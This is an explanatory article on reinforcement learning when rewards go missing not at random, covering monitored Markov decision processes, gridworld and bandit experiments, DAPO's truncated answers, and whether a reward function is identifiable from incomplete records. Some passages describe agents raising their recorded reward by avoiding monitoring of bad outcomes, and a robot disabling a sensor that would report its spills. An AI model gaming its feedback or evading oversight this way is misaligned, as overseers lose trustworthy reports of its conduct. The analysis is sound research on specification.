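# Reward specification when feedback is missing not at random

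## What does it mean for rewards to be missing not at random?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher total. The rule that determines the reward is the reward function. Textbook accounts assume that a reward arrives after every action, but in practice many never arrive because a supervisor goes home, a sensor breaks, or a patient skips the follow-up questionnaire. How much this matters depends on why the reward is missing. If sicker patients skip the questionnaire more often, the scores that do arrive come from an unusually healthy group, and a program that learns from them will overrate the treatment. Rewards are missing not at random when their chance of going missing depends on their own unseen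 value.

### The decision problem and its rewards

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which describes its current situation, and picks an action *a*. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function gives the reward *r*, which may be a fixed number for that state and action or a random draw around an average. The process is called "Markov" because what comes next depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

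*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that does household chores and gets its scores from the homeowner and smart sensors. The owner is sometimes out, and the sensors cover only part of the house. In this case, "the reward" can mean several things. The intended behaviour is what the owner wants from the robot, in every room and at every hour. The reward function expresses this in numbers, such as +1 for a clean dish and −1 for water on the floor, whether or not anyone is there to record them. A recorded reward is a number that reaches the robot's learning program. The evaluators are the owner and the sensors, which supply the numbers. The robot may also have a reward model, a predictor that it fits to the recorded rewards and uses to estimate the others. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen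 and Bowling, 2026) uses a neural network as the reward model for a simulated robot that waters house plants.

The step from intended behaviour to reward function can already fail. It rests on the reward hypothesis, repeated in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under four assumptions that fix the hypothesis's meaning, it holds for Markov reward functions exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward function captures the task.

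It therefore helps to ask separately whether a suitable reward function exists, whether the available feedback is enough to identify it, and whether training on that feedback produces the desired behaviour. A failure at any of these points could explain why a robot leaves puddles in the hall. Missing rewards reduce the evidence about a suitable function, and so affect what the robot learns, but they don't affect whether such a function exists.

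### Three kinds of missingness

The vocabulary for missing data comes from statistics. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes values go missing. Before that, the popular practice was to assume that values go missing purely by chance, according to Mohan and Pearl (2018) in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*. Rubin's paper led to a classification with three categories, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the paper does not contain the term for the mildest, "missing completely at random".

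For rewards, the categories become conditions on a single quantity. Let O = 1 if a reward enters the record and O = 0 if it does not. The recording probability is

e(s, a, r) = P(O = 1 | s, a, r),

the chance that a reward of size *r*, earned by action *a* in state *s*, enters the record. Statisticians call it the propensity, and Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, define it in this form. Suppose now that the robot mops the kitchen, and that the result is worth +1 if the floor dries clean and −1 if it dries in streaks.

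Rewards are missing completely at random if e(s, a, r) is the same for every state, action and reward. For example, a faulty wireless link that loses three in ten ratings, whether good or bad, gives e = 0.7 in every case.

Rewards are missing at random if the probability of recording a reward may depend on the state and action but, given these, does not depend on the reward *r*. This probability can then be written e(s, a). Suppose the owner rates nine in ten moppings in the evening and one in ten during working hours. The robot has a clock, so its state includes the hour, and at any given hour a streaky floor is as likely to be rated as a clean one. The name is unfortunate because the gaps in this record follow a daily pattern. Mohan and Pearl list several authors who call it a misnomer, since the randomness holds only after accounting for the observed facts.

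Rewards are missing not at random if, for at least one state and action, two possible rewards have different chances of being recorded. An owner who is at home all day might remark on 80 per cent of streaky floors and only 20 per cent of clean ones, so that e(s, a, −1) = 0.8 and e(s, a, +1) = 0.2. If the robot leaves 80 floors in 100 clean, the record will hold about 16 compliments and 16 complaints, and the robot will appear to fail half the time. Wei and colleagues give an example from digital marketing, where the reward is a sale. Large purchases often involve two devices or trigger a manual review, which breaks the link between advertisement and sale, while cases with no purchase remain fully visible.

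Whether rewards are missing at random or not at random depends on what the learner can see. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms relative to a chosen set of variables. Imagine that floors dry better in an empty house because nobody walks on them, and that the owner gives fewer ratings when out. If the robot can tell whether the owner is home, the rewards are missing at random. If it cannot, the clean floors in its experience come disproportionately from empty-house days and go unrated more often, so the same rewards are missing not at random, even though the owner never deliberately withheld a good rating. Mathur and colleagues show that a learner should not take in every variable it can get, because including even a fully recorded variable can create a dependence that was absent without it. In their analysis of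 survey data from Stockholm, income appeared to be such a variable, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

The conditions describe the process that produces a record, not the particular record. Seaman and colleagues recount an exchange between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, over a data set in which nothing was missing. Heitjan called the data missing at random, following Rubin's original definition, which concerns only the pattern that occurred. Diggle disagreed, because the chance of observing each value depended on the value. Diggle's usage suits a learning agent better, because the agent will keep collecting data from the same process. An owner who prefers to complain is still selective in a week when, by luck, every floor got a rating.

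The three labels don't describe one further case well. If the state and action fully determine a reward, it cannot be missing not at random in the sense above, because its value adds no information to what the learner already sees. Suppose breaking a vase always has a reward of −10, but the owner is too polite ever to mention it. The probability of recording that reward is then zero. The reward is missing at random by definition, yet the −10 will never appear in a record of any length. This example violates positivity, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being recorded. The learner has no data from which to estimate the reward for breaking a vase, which is a different problem from the distorted average that selective recording produces.

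### Sparse, delayed, false and missing rewards

Reinforcement learning has other well-known troubles with feedback, and they are easy to confuse with missing rewards.

| Reward | What happens in the house | What reaches the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Only a finished chore is worth anything; each step on the way is worth zero | A true 0 at most steps, then +1 |
| Delayed | The penalty for a spill falls due when the owner finds the wet floor | A true −1, hours after the spill |
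| False | A faulty sensor reports a puddle as a clean floor | +1 where the true reward is −1 |
| Missing | The robot spills water where no person or sensor can notice | No number at all |

A zero in a sparse-reward task means that the step was worth nothing, whereas a missing reward has a value that the robot does not know. Recording a missing reward as zero treats an unknown value as a known one. Plentiful feedback elsewhere does not solve this problem. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. In one version, every empty cell carries a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin, so the agent sees informative rewards at nearly every step. But it can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries its own penalty. An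 agent that assumes the best about anything it has not yet seen rates the two coins equally and keeps taking the small one because it is closer.

Parisi and colleagues object to treating a spill in an empty house as a case of delay, with the penalty arriving when the owner comes home, because the water may dry first or the robot may spill only where the owner will not look. If the penalty depended on the owner finding the water, such spills would carry none. Treating the reward as missing means that each spill still carries its usual penalty, but the robot does not observe it.

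Rewards can be false even when no one intends to mislead the agent. Engineers often clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1 to keep training stable. In a small example from Parisi and colleagues, one round trip earns −10 and +2, and another earns −1 and +1. Clipping turns both into −1 and +1, so an agent that sees only the clipped rewards cannot distinguish a net loss of 8 from breaking even.

An unobserved reward also differs from an unobserved state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for hidden states, a robot with a fogged camera has to infer whether the floor is wet before it can act sensibly. A robot with a missing reward can see the puddle and lacks only the judgement on it. A gap in the state makes it harder both to choose an action and to learn from the outcome, while a gap in the reward affects only learning, because a finished policy needs the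 state to run but not the reward. Both gaps can occur together. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) applies the same three categories to missing parts of the state and assumes that rewards are always observed.

### The monitored Markov decision process

Parisi and colleagues designed the monitored Markov decision process for settings where rewards exist but the agent does not always observe them. It combines an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process with a state sᵉ, an action aᵉ and a reward rᵉ. The monitor has its own state sᵐ (such as whether the owner is home or whether a sensor is on), action aᵐ (such as asking for a rating) and reward rᵐ, which is often a small penalty for asking.

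At each step the agent sees both states and picks an action for each process. The environment generates rᵉ. A monitor function then takes rᵉ and the monitor's state and action, and shows the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward shown". Both states then move on, and the monitor's next state may depend on events in the environment, since a robot can roll out of a sensor's range. The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, where rᵉ is the true reward whether or not the agent sees it. In the corridor with the coins, the best policy is therefore to walk to the large coin and leave the button alone, because the coin counts in full even though the agent sees only ⊥. Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that the ordinary decision process is a special case with one monitor state, one monitor action, rᵐ always zero and every reward visible.

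The definition allows a monitor to return arbitrary numbers, such as a constant zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by assuming a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or ⊥. The recording probability is then the chance that the output is anything other than ⊥, where *s* and *a* now cover both processes. A truthful monitor can still report some rewards more often than others. For example, an owner who reports every streaky floor but only one clean floor in five never gives a false score. Because the monitor function receives rᵉ as an input, the framework can represent rewards that are missing not at random. In the original paper's three test problems, however, whether a reward appears depends on a request or a switch that the agent can see, so the rewards are missing at random.

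The monitor is modeled separately from the environment, rather than merged with it into one larger state, because it changes what the agent sees but not the true reward. Kazemipour and colleagues observe that if a supervisor leaves the room, the task stays the same, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. With this separation, a robot can learn from one scolding that spilling water is bad and apply the lesson when the owner is out. If a single state included the owner's whereabouts, "spill, owner home" and "spill, owner away" would be different situations, and nothing learned about one would carry over to the other unless the designers arranged for it. The separation also lets the robot try unfamiliar actions while the owner is there to score them and act cautiously otherwise, and lets designers move it to new chores under the same monitor.

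This convenience rests on an assumption that the robot cannot check. Some behaviour is better or worse depending on who is home. For example, vacuuming at noon bothers nobody in an empty flat but may wake a sleeping owner. The owner's presence then belongs in the environment's state as well as the monitor's. The designers have to know this beforehand, because the robot receives no rewards in the empty flat that could reveal their mistake.

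Whether a reward is recorded can depend on its value in at least two ways that matter for specifying behaviour. First, some work is hard to judge. An owner who cannot tell whether the robot descaled the boiler properly gives no score, and such jobs may also be the ones that go wrong most often. Second, the agent may interfere with the record, as when a robot disables the sensor that would have reported its spills.

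## What goes wrong if missing rewards are dropped or counted as zero?

Two easy ways to handle a missing reward are to drop the case or to count the reward as zero. Both let ordinary training software run unchanged, but both can make the learner settle on the worse of two options, however much data it collects.

### Two options and a selective log

Here is an invented example. A coding agent can repair a bug with a small fix, which works 60 per cent of the time, or with a large rewrite, which works 50 per cent of the time. Success has a reward of 1 and failure a reward of 0, so the agent should choose the fix. A test server logs the outcomes but loses some of them. It logs half of all fixes, whatever the result. For rewrites, it logs 80 per cent of the successes and only 20 per cent of the failures, because a failed rewrite tends to crash the server before the result reaches the log. These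 are the expected counts:

| | Small fix | Large rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successes, in the log / in total | 30 / 60 | 40 / 50 |
| Failures, in the log / in total | 20 / 40 | 10 / 50 |
| Missing outcomes | 50 | 50 |
| True success rate | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Estimate with gaps dropped | 30/50 = 0.6 | 40/50 = 0.8 |
| Estimate with gaps counted as zero | 30/100 = 0.3 | 40/100 = 0.4 |

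The rewrite scores higher whether missing rewards are dropped or counted as zero. Counting the gaps wouldn't reveal the problem, because the log holds half of the outcomes for each option. Even after 100,000 rewrites, the estimate would still be wrong at about 0.8, though its margin of error would be smaller.

The size of the error follows from the recording probability, written here as e(r) because the state and action stay fixed. The average of the recorded rewards is

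E[r | O = 1] = E[r] + Cov(r, e(r)) / E[e(r)],

where E[r] is the true average, E[e(r)] is the share of outcomes that enter the record, and the covariance Cov(r, e(r)) is positive if higher rewards have a better chance of getting in. For the fix the covariance is zero, and the average is right. For the rewrite it is 0.15, which divided by 0.5 gives the error of 0.3.

Counting missing rewards as zero gives the average of the recorded rewards multiplied by E[e(r)], the share of rewards that are recorded. When two options have the same share, as here, dropping missing rewards and counting them as zero always rank the options the same way. Using another constant instead of zero would not help either, because it would raise or lower both estimates by the same amount.

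A milder distortion would have been enough to cause the wrong choice. Dropping the gaps multiplies the odds of success by e(1)/e(0), the ratio of the two recording probabilities. The true odds are 1.5 to 1 for the fix and 1 to 1 for the rewrite, so the rewrite looks better once its successes are recorded more than 1.5 times as often as its failures. The agent chooses wrongly because the ratio differs between the options. If it were the same for both and above 1, the agent would overrate both but still choose the fix.

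Counting gaps as zero can also fail where dropping them works. Suppose the server still logs half of the fixes but now logs nine in ten rewrites, regardless of the result. The rewards are then missing at random, and dropping the gaps gives the correct estimates of 0.6 and 0.5. Counting them as zero gives 0.3 and 0.45, so the rewrite looks better only because the server loses fewer of its results.

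### What a learner does with the wrong averages

An agent that learns as it acts uses such estimates to decide what to try next, so it might notice its mistake. Palomba (2025), in *Sequential Decision Problems with Missing Feedback*, examined this possibility in a multi-armed bandit, a task in which the learner picks repeatedly from a fixed set of options and nothing carries over from one round to the next. The learner used the upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method that averages each option's recorded rewards, adds a bonus that shrinks as the option gets more tries, and picks the option with the highest total. Palomba measured failure by regret, the expected reward that the learner forgoes by not always picking the best option. Rounds with a missing reward also count towards regret.

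If rewards go missing for reasons unrelated to their values, the gaps only slow the learner down. Palomba proves that regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulation of two options with true average rewards of 0.5 and 1, the learner saw 25 per cent of the rewards from the worse option and 90 per cent of those from the better one. It found the better option, but took longer than a learner that saw every reward.

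The result changed when the gaps in the record depended on the rewards. Palomba kept the same true averages and recording rates, but a background variable now both raised the reward and made it more likely to be recorded. For the worse option, only about the top quarter of cases were recorded, and the recorded average rose from 0.5 to 1.16. The better option lost few cases, and its recorded average rose only from 1 to 1.08. After 5,000 rounds the algorithm was choosing the better option only about a quarter of the time, and Palomba expects that share to fall slowly towards zero. Regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner was no longer improving. The exploration bonus could not help, because it corrects for averages based on too few observations, and these averages were wrong because of which rewards were recorded.

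Counting missing rewards as zero would have picked the right option in this simulation. Multiplying Palomba's recorded averages by the recording rates gives about 0.29 for the worse option and 0.97 for the better one. But this method favours the option whose rewards are recorded more often, and the simulation was designed so that this was the better option.

The background variable in the simulation is observable, and rewards are missing at random once a learner takes it into account. Palomba's algorithm uses the variable to correct the averages. The standard algorithm ignores it, so the rewards it learns from are missing not at random.

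Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcomes* that a learner that ignores missing outcomes, or assumes they are missing at random, may accumulate regret at a constant rate. Their claim that its estimates will invariably be biased is too strong as a general rule, because the averages converge to the true values in Palomba's case, where the gaps are unrelated to the rewards.

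### When an action also changes the state

In a bandit, the learner loses one number when a case is dropped. In a Markov decision process, it can also lose information about where an action leads. Parisi and colleagues tested this in three small gridworlds. The rewards were missing at random, so none of the failures comes from selective recording.

Each grid has nine cells. The agent starts in the top-left corner and earns 1 for reaching the goal. An episode ends at the goal or after 50 steps. In the Simple grid, every other move is worth 0. At each step the agent may request monitoring, which reveals that step's reward but subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. The Penalty grid adds cells worth −10. The Button grid keeps the penalty cells but replaces the request action with a button on the wall of one cell. The agent turns monitoring on or off by bumping into the button, and loses 0.2 for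 every step while monitoring is on. In the first two grids, the best policy walks safely to the goal and never requests monitoring. In the Button grid, the best policy also walks safely to the goal, and turns monitoring off along the way if it was on when the episode began.

All five versions of the agent used Q-learning. This method keeps a table with a value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After every step, the learner moves the entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The update needs a reward, and the versions differed in what they did when the monitor showed ⊥ instead. Each version arrived at the same policies in all 100 runs, within 10,000 steps:

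| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Asks on the step into the goal | Crosses penalty cells without asking | Presses the button, ignoring penalty cells, then goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Asks at every step | Asks at every step | Moves at random while monitoring is off |
| Two value tables, added together | Optimal | Optimal | Bumps into the wall in the starting corner if monitoring is on |
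| Two value tables, used in turn | Optimal | Optimal | Leaves monitoring on |
| Reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

If missing rewards are counted as zero, an unmonitored step onto a penalty cell is recorded as 0 when its true reward is −10. The agent therefore walks across these cells without asking for monitoring. It does ask on the step into the goal, because asking raises the recorded reward from 0 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The agent can thus increase its recorded total by leaving bad outcomes unobserved. Parisi and colleagues found that other constants also do poorly. If every missing reward counts as −10, an unmonitored step looks as bad as a penalty cell, so the agent has reason to ask for monitoring on every step. If every missing reward counts as +1, wandering about unmonitored looks better than finishing.

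Skipping the update avoids making up a reward, but the entry for an unmonitored action then keeps its starting value forever. If that value is low, every monitored action soon looks better, so the agent always asks for monitoring. In the Button grid with monitoring off, the agent skips every update and never learns its way around, because it also discards what it saw about which cell each move leads to.

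The versions with two tables keep more of that information. One table tracks environment rewards and changes only when the agent sees a reward. The other tracks monitoring costs, which are always visible. This was enough for the first two grids, where the agent learned from a monitored visit that a penalty cell is bad and also avoided it when unmonitored.

Both ways of combining the tables failed on the Button grid. In the starting corner with monitoring on, "down" scores highest in the environment table because it begins the safe route. "Right" scores highest in the monitoring table because crossing the penalty cells ends the episode sooner, which also ends the monitoring penalties. Bumping into the wall scores well in both, because each table's scores are calculated as if the best move in that table will follow. It therefore has the highest combined score, even though it gets the agent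 nowhere. When the agent instead picks its move from the environment table and considers the monitoring penalties only afterwards, it takes the safe route but never turns monitoring off. Pressing the button requires a movement in the environment, and the environment table scores that movement only as a detour.

The reward model avoids both problems. It stores the average reward seen so far for each environment state and action, and uses that average in every update. The learner can therefore learn from every step, and a single value table combines penalties, the goal reward and monitoring fees. Because the average depends only on the environment's state and action, a penalty cell counts as −10 whether or not the reward is observed. The method had to wait until it had seen enough rewards, and when rewards were noisy, an agent that saw all of them learned up to twice as fast. The method's guarantee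 of eventually finding the best policy requires, among other conditions, that the agent can observe every environment reward at some point and that the monitor is truthful.

This success does not carry over to the coding agent. The model keeps a running average of the recorded rewards, which leaves out the missing ones. In the gridworlds that average is correct, because a move earns the same reward on average whether or not the agent sees the reward. On the test server's log, the model would learn 0.6 for the fix and 0.8 for the rewrite, then fill in each of the rewrite's 50 missing outcomes as 0.8. The model repairs the damage that gaps do to learning over many steps, but it assumes that the recorded rewards are typical of the missing ones.

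### The plant-watering robot

The nine-cell task is small enough to use tables. Mohammedalamen and Bowling repeated the comparison in a task with more than 10²¹ possible states, which requires neural networks instead. A simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants. It earns +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. An episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step the robot can choose to see its reward for a penalty of 0.2.

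The robot with a reward model again did best. It soon stopped asking for monitoring and came close to the best achievable return. Each method's score was the area under its training curve, which rewards learning both fast and well, and the comparison was repeated at several learning rates. At the reward model's best learning rate, it scored 20.00, the robot that counted missing rewards as zero scored 14.27, and the robot that skipped them scored −0.96. The 14.27 was also the zero-counting robot's best result, while the skipping robot never scored above −0.91 at any of the learning rates.

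The two simple methods differed, however, in when they asked for monitoring. In the gridworld, the agent that counted missing rewards as zero asked only where it could collect a positive reward, while the agent that skipped them asked all the time. With the plants, the pattern was reversed. The robot that counted missing rewards as zero asked at every step, and the one that skipped them asked only when watering. The paper explains only the skipping robot's behaviour, on the grounds that it learns only from steps with a visible reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave the same explanation for the same pattern in a 2025 preprint. This hardly settles the matter, because the skipping agent in the gridworld also learned only from such steps, yet it asked everywhere. They give no reason for the other robot's behaviour, which is odder because an ordinary move earns 0 whether the robot asks or not,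 so asking seems to lose 0.2 for nothing. The neural network may have spread the benefit of asking from the watering steps to all the others, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

The pattern helps explain the scores. A robot that always asks has no missing rewards, so it can learn to water properly. The fee for asking lowers its score by 20 points over a 100-step episode, before discounting.

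In another version of the task, monitoring covers only the left half of the room and the robot cannot ask for more. The robot that counted missing rewards as zero watered the plants on the left, neglected those on the right, and often poured water on the floor. This fits how it treats missing rewards, since watering a dry plant on the right and spilling water beside it both count as zero. The robot that dropped missing rewards watered some plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

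### When dropping helps

Dropping missing outcomes has nevertheless helped in training language models. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a rule gives +1 to an answer that matches the known solution and −1 to any other. To limit computation, the system cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length. A truncated answer may not have reached a final result, and nobody knows whether it would have been right.

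The usual practice was to give truncated answers a punitive reward. *DAPO* points out that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. The developers therefore left truncated answers out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that these answers neither rewarded nor penalised the model. Training became more stable, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36, with each score averaged over 32 attempts at the test.

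This shows that dropping missing rewards worked better than replacing them with a penalty. Whether dropping them was correct depends on how often the answers that the system cut off would have been right. Suppose that, of 16 answers to a problem, 8 finish and 4 of those are right. If 4 of the 8 truncated answers would also have been right, the model's true success rate is 50 per cent. Dropping the truncated answers gives that rate, while counting them as failures gives 25 per cent. If none of the 8 would have been right, the true rate is 25 per cent, but dropping them still gives 50 per cent. Dropping truncated answers therefore assumes that, on a given problem, they would have succeeded about as often as finished ones.

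There is reason to doubt that they would have. The developers observed that excessively long answers often contain gibberish and repeated words. If such answers fail more often than the rest, their rewards are missing not at random, and dropping them spares the model a penalty it ought to receive. The developers later brought back a gentler penalty, which starts at zero for answers of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and grows steadily to −1 at the cut-off of 20,480. Another change to the training method had already raised the score from 36 to 38, and adding the penalty raised it to 41. Because the developers added these changes one at a time in a single order, we can't tell from the figures how much each would contribute alone.

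The right treatment also depends on what the designers want. If an answer is useful only when it fits within the limit, a truncated answer has failed, and the −1 is its true reward. If they want correct reasoning at any length, the limit only saves computing time, and the reward for a truncated answer is missing. The two changes in *DAPO* reflect both aims, because the developers did not want to punish good reasoning for its length but did want shorter answers.

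## Does a reward function still specify behaviour that nobody scores?

A reward function assigns a number to every state and action, so it ranks the robot's possible policies for an empty house as well as for a full one. Parisi and colleagues note that the definition of the best policy doesn't involve the monitor function. If rewards are bounded, the rules stay the same over time and γ is below 1, at least one best policy exists, however few rewards the agent sees. This doesn't guarantee that the agent can find that policy from the rewards it does see.

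### Two houses with the same record

A short argument gives reason for doubt:

1. A reward function ranks policies by their expected return, and unrecorded rewards count towards the return.
2. A learner has no information about rewards beyond what can enter the record.
3. Two reward functions that agree on everything recordable produce the same records with the same probabilities.
4. If no policy is best under both functions, a learner that settles on one policy is wrong under at least one of them, however much data it collects.

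In the earlier example, the owner is too polite to mention a broken vase. The robot can dust a shelf quickly, for a recorded reward of 2, or carefully, for a recorded reward of 1, but quick dusting knocks over the vase. In one house the vase was an heirloom and its loss is worth −10, so quick dusting has a true reward of −8 and careful dusting is best. In another house the owner never liked the vase, so its loss is worth 0 and quick dusting is best. The robot gets the same scores in both houses, however many shelves it dusts. A robot built to dust carefully by default would do well in the first house, but only because its makers guessed correctly.

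A learner can infer unseen rewards from similar ones it has seen, but this takes information beyond the recorded scores. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that a neural network used as a reward model could reach near-optimal behaviour in plant-watering tasks where some rewards never appear. If only the left half of a room is monitored, the scores fit a reward function that favours watering on the right and one that penalises it equally well. The network probably chose well because it sees the room from the robot's position, so a dry plant looks much the same on either side. It would have made the same choice if the owner had wanted the plants on the right kept dry. The extra information came from the network's design, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling warn that such extrapolation can also produce undesirable behaviour.

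Designers can add other evidence, such as demonstrations of good cleaning, but they still need assumptions to interpret it. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that no type of data shows a reward function directly, so every method must assume some link between the two. A method that learns from demonstrations, for instance, has to assume how closely people's behaviour follows their preferences.

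"Everything recordable" must also include silence. If an owner complains about every streaky floor and never praises a clean one, a robot that knows this habit can take silence as approval. Two reward functions that differ only in how often a floor counts as bad would then lead to different amounts of silence, so the robot could tell them apart.

### When the record is enough

Parisi and colleagues give three conditions under which they prove that a learner can find the best policy in a finite problem:

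- **Every state is reachable.** The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. A robot that can fall into the cellar and never get out breaks this condition.
- **Every reward is sometimes visible.** For each environment state and action, the reward appears under some circumstances. The owner may never watch the robot mop at night, as long as the owner sometimes watches the same mopping by day.
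- **The monitor is truthful.** It shows the true reward or nothing.

The proof uses the reward-model learner that succeeded in the gridworlds. It explores less and less but never stops, so it observes the reward for every state and action again and again, and its running averages converge to the true average rewards. Expected return is a sum of expected rewards, so replacing each reward with its average leaves the value of every policy unchanged. In the long run the learner is doing ordinary Q-learning with every reward filled in, which finds the best policy if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

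The averaging step needs one more assumption. Take two houses in which the robot cannot see streaks for itself. Sweeping is always worth 0.3 and the owner always scores it. Mopping is worth +1 if the floor dries clean and −1 if it dries in streaks:

| | First house | Second house |
|---|---|---|
| Mopped floors that dry clean | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the owner scores a clean floor | 20% | 32% |
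| Chance that the owner scores a streaky floor | 80% | 32% |
| Moppings followed by +1 / −1 / silence | 16% / 16% / 68% | 16% / 16% / 68% |
| True average reward for mopping | 0.6 | 0 |

Mopping is best in the first house and sweeping in the second, but the two houses have identical records, including which rewards are missing. No learner can succeed in both. Since both houses can meet all three conditions, the conditions are not sufficient as stated. The proof holds if each state and action has a fixed reward, or if the chance of recording a reward doesn't depend on its value. In an appendix definition, Kazemipour and colleagues include the missing requirement that the recorded rewards for each state and action must average to the true mean. The first owner's recorded rewards don't meet this requirement because rewards are missing not at random.

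### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

In the vase example, the robot had two candidate reward functions. In general, many reward functions may fit everything an agent could ever record. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a monitored problem solvable if at least one policy is best under all the functions that fit, and unsolvable otherwise. A problem is hopeless if every policy is best under at least one function that fits.

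A house where no score ever appears is hopeless for learning the chores, because the record fits a reward function that values all behaviour equally. The robot could still learn to avoid monitoring fees, which it always sees. The house with the vase is unsolvable but not hopeless. If leaving the shelf dusty earns a visible −1, the robot can rule out doing so, because careful dusting is better whatever the vase was worth.

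Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a problem is solvable only if exactly one reward function fits. Suppose the robot starts each day by rolling off its charging dock, has no other way to begin, and never gets a score for this step. Infinitely many reward functions fit, one for each possible reward for that step. But every policy collects that reward once, at the same moment, so it can't change which policy is best. The problem is therefore solvable under the looser definition but not under the strict one.

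Known limits on rewards can have the same effect. If no reward can exceed 1 and a single job, mopping, earns a visible reward of 1, the robot can safely mop without knowing what polishing would earn. If mopping earns only 0.5, polishing might be worth 0.8 or −0.3, and no choice is best in both cases.

The looser definition is the better test for a robot that stays in one house, because a designer who followed the strict one might pay for a sensor on the dock that could never improve the robot's behaviour. The strict definition becomes useful when the designer wants to reuse the reward function elsewhere, such as in a house with two ways off the dock, where the value of each matters. Kazemipour and colleagues propose a fallback policy that assumes the worst about rewards that can never appear. It makes the right choice in both the dock example and the case where mopping earns 1.

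Sparse rewards create no such ambiguity. Their zeros are true rewards, so two functions that disagree about any step the robot can reach will eventually produce different records. Sparse rewards are instead hard to find. If the only +1 comes after ten correct moves in a row, with four options at each, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* distinguishes reward that defines a task from reward that serves as "bread crumbs" to help an agent learn it. A sparse reward can define the task completely while giving the agent almost no help in learning it. Designers can add help, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. This bonus contains no information about whether the broken vase mattered, but Parisi and colleagues expect such bonuses to help with missing rewards too, only by improving exploration.

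### Limits that remain when every reward is visible

So far the argument has assumed that some reward function captures what the owner wants. For some goals no Markov reward function does, even with a complete record. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen and then the hall, using either a mop or a vacuum cleaner in each, and the owner wants the same method in both rooms so that the floors match. A Markov reward can depend only on the current room and method, so each choice has a fixed score. If J is a policy's expected return, then

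J(mop, mop) + J(vacuum, vacuum) = J(mop, vacuum) + J(vacuum, mop),

because both sides add up the same four scores. The two matching policies therefore cannot both beat the two mixed ones. The designer can solve this by including the method used in the kitchen in the state that the robot sees in the hall.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, whether the designer states the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. In one small example, three of four policies are acceptable, and any reward function that makes all three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. A reward function can still rank the fourth policy last, but only by favouring some acceptable policies over others. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function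 or show that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which reward functions can express three further classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the designer cares about risk as well as the average result.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* approaches the same limit through the owner's preferences between possible histories. Four of its five axioms come from classical utility theory:

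- **Completeness:** the owner can compare any two options, or else finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** for any option that ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step before two different histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step. This factor can weaken or erase a preference but cannot reverse it. The owner who wants matching floors violates the axiom, because this owner prefers a mopped hall after a mopped kitchen and a vacuumed hall after a vacuumed kitchen.

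Kazemipour and colleagues cite this work when they describe the reward as sufficient to define the agent's task. The theorem supports them only for owners whose preferences satisfy all five axioms, and completeness is a restrictive one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. An owner may have no view on whether the robot should save water or spare a neighbour some noise, which is different from finding the two equally good. In that case the owner has no reward value to report, so treating their silence as a missing reward would be a mistake.

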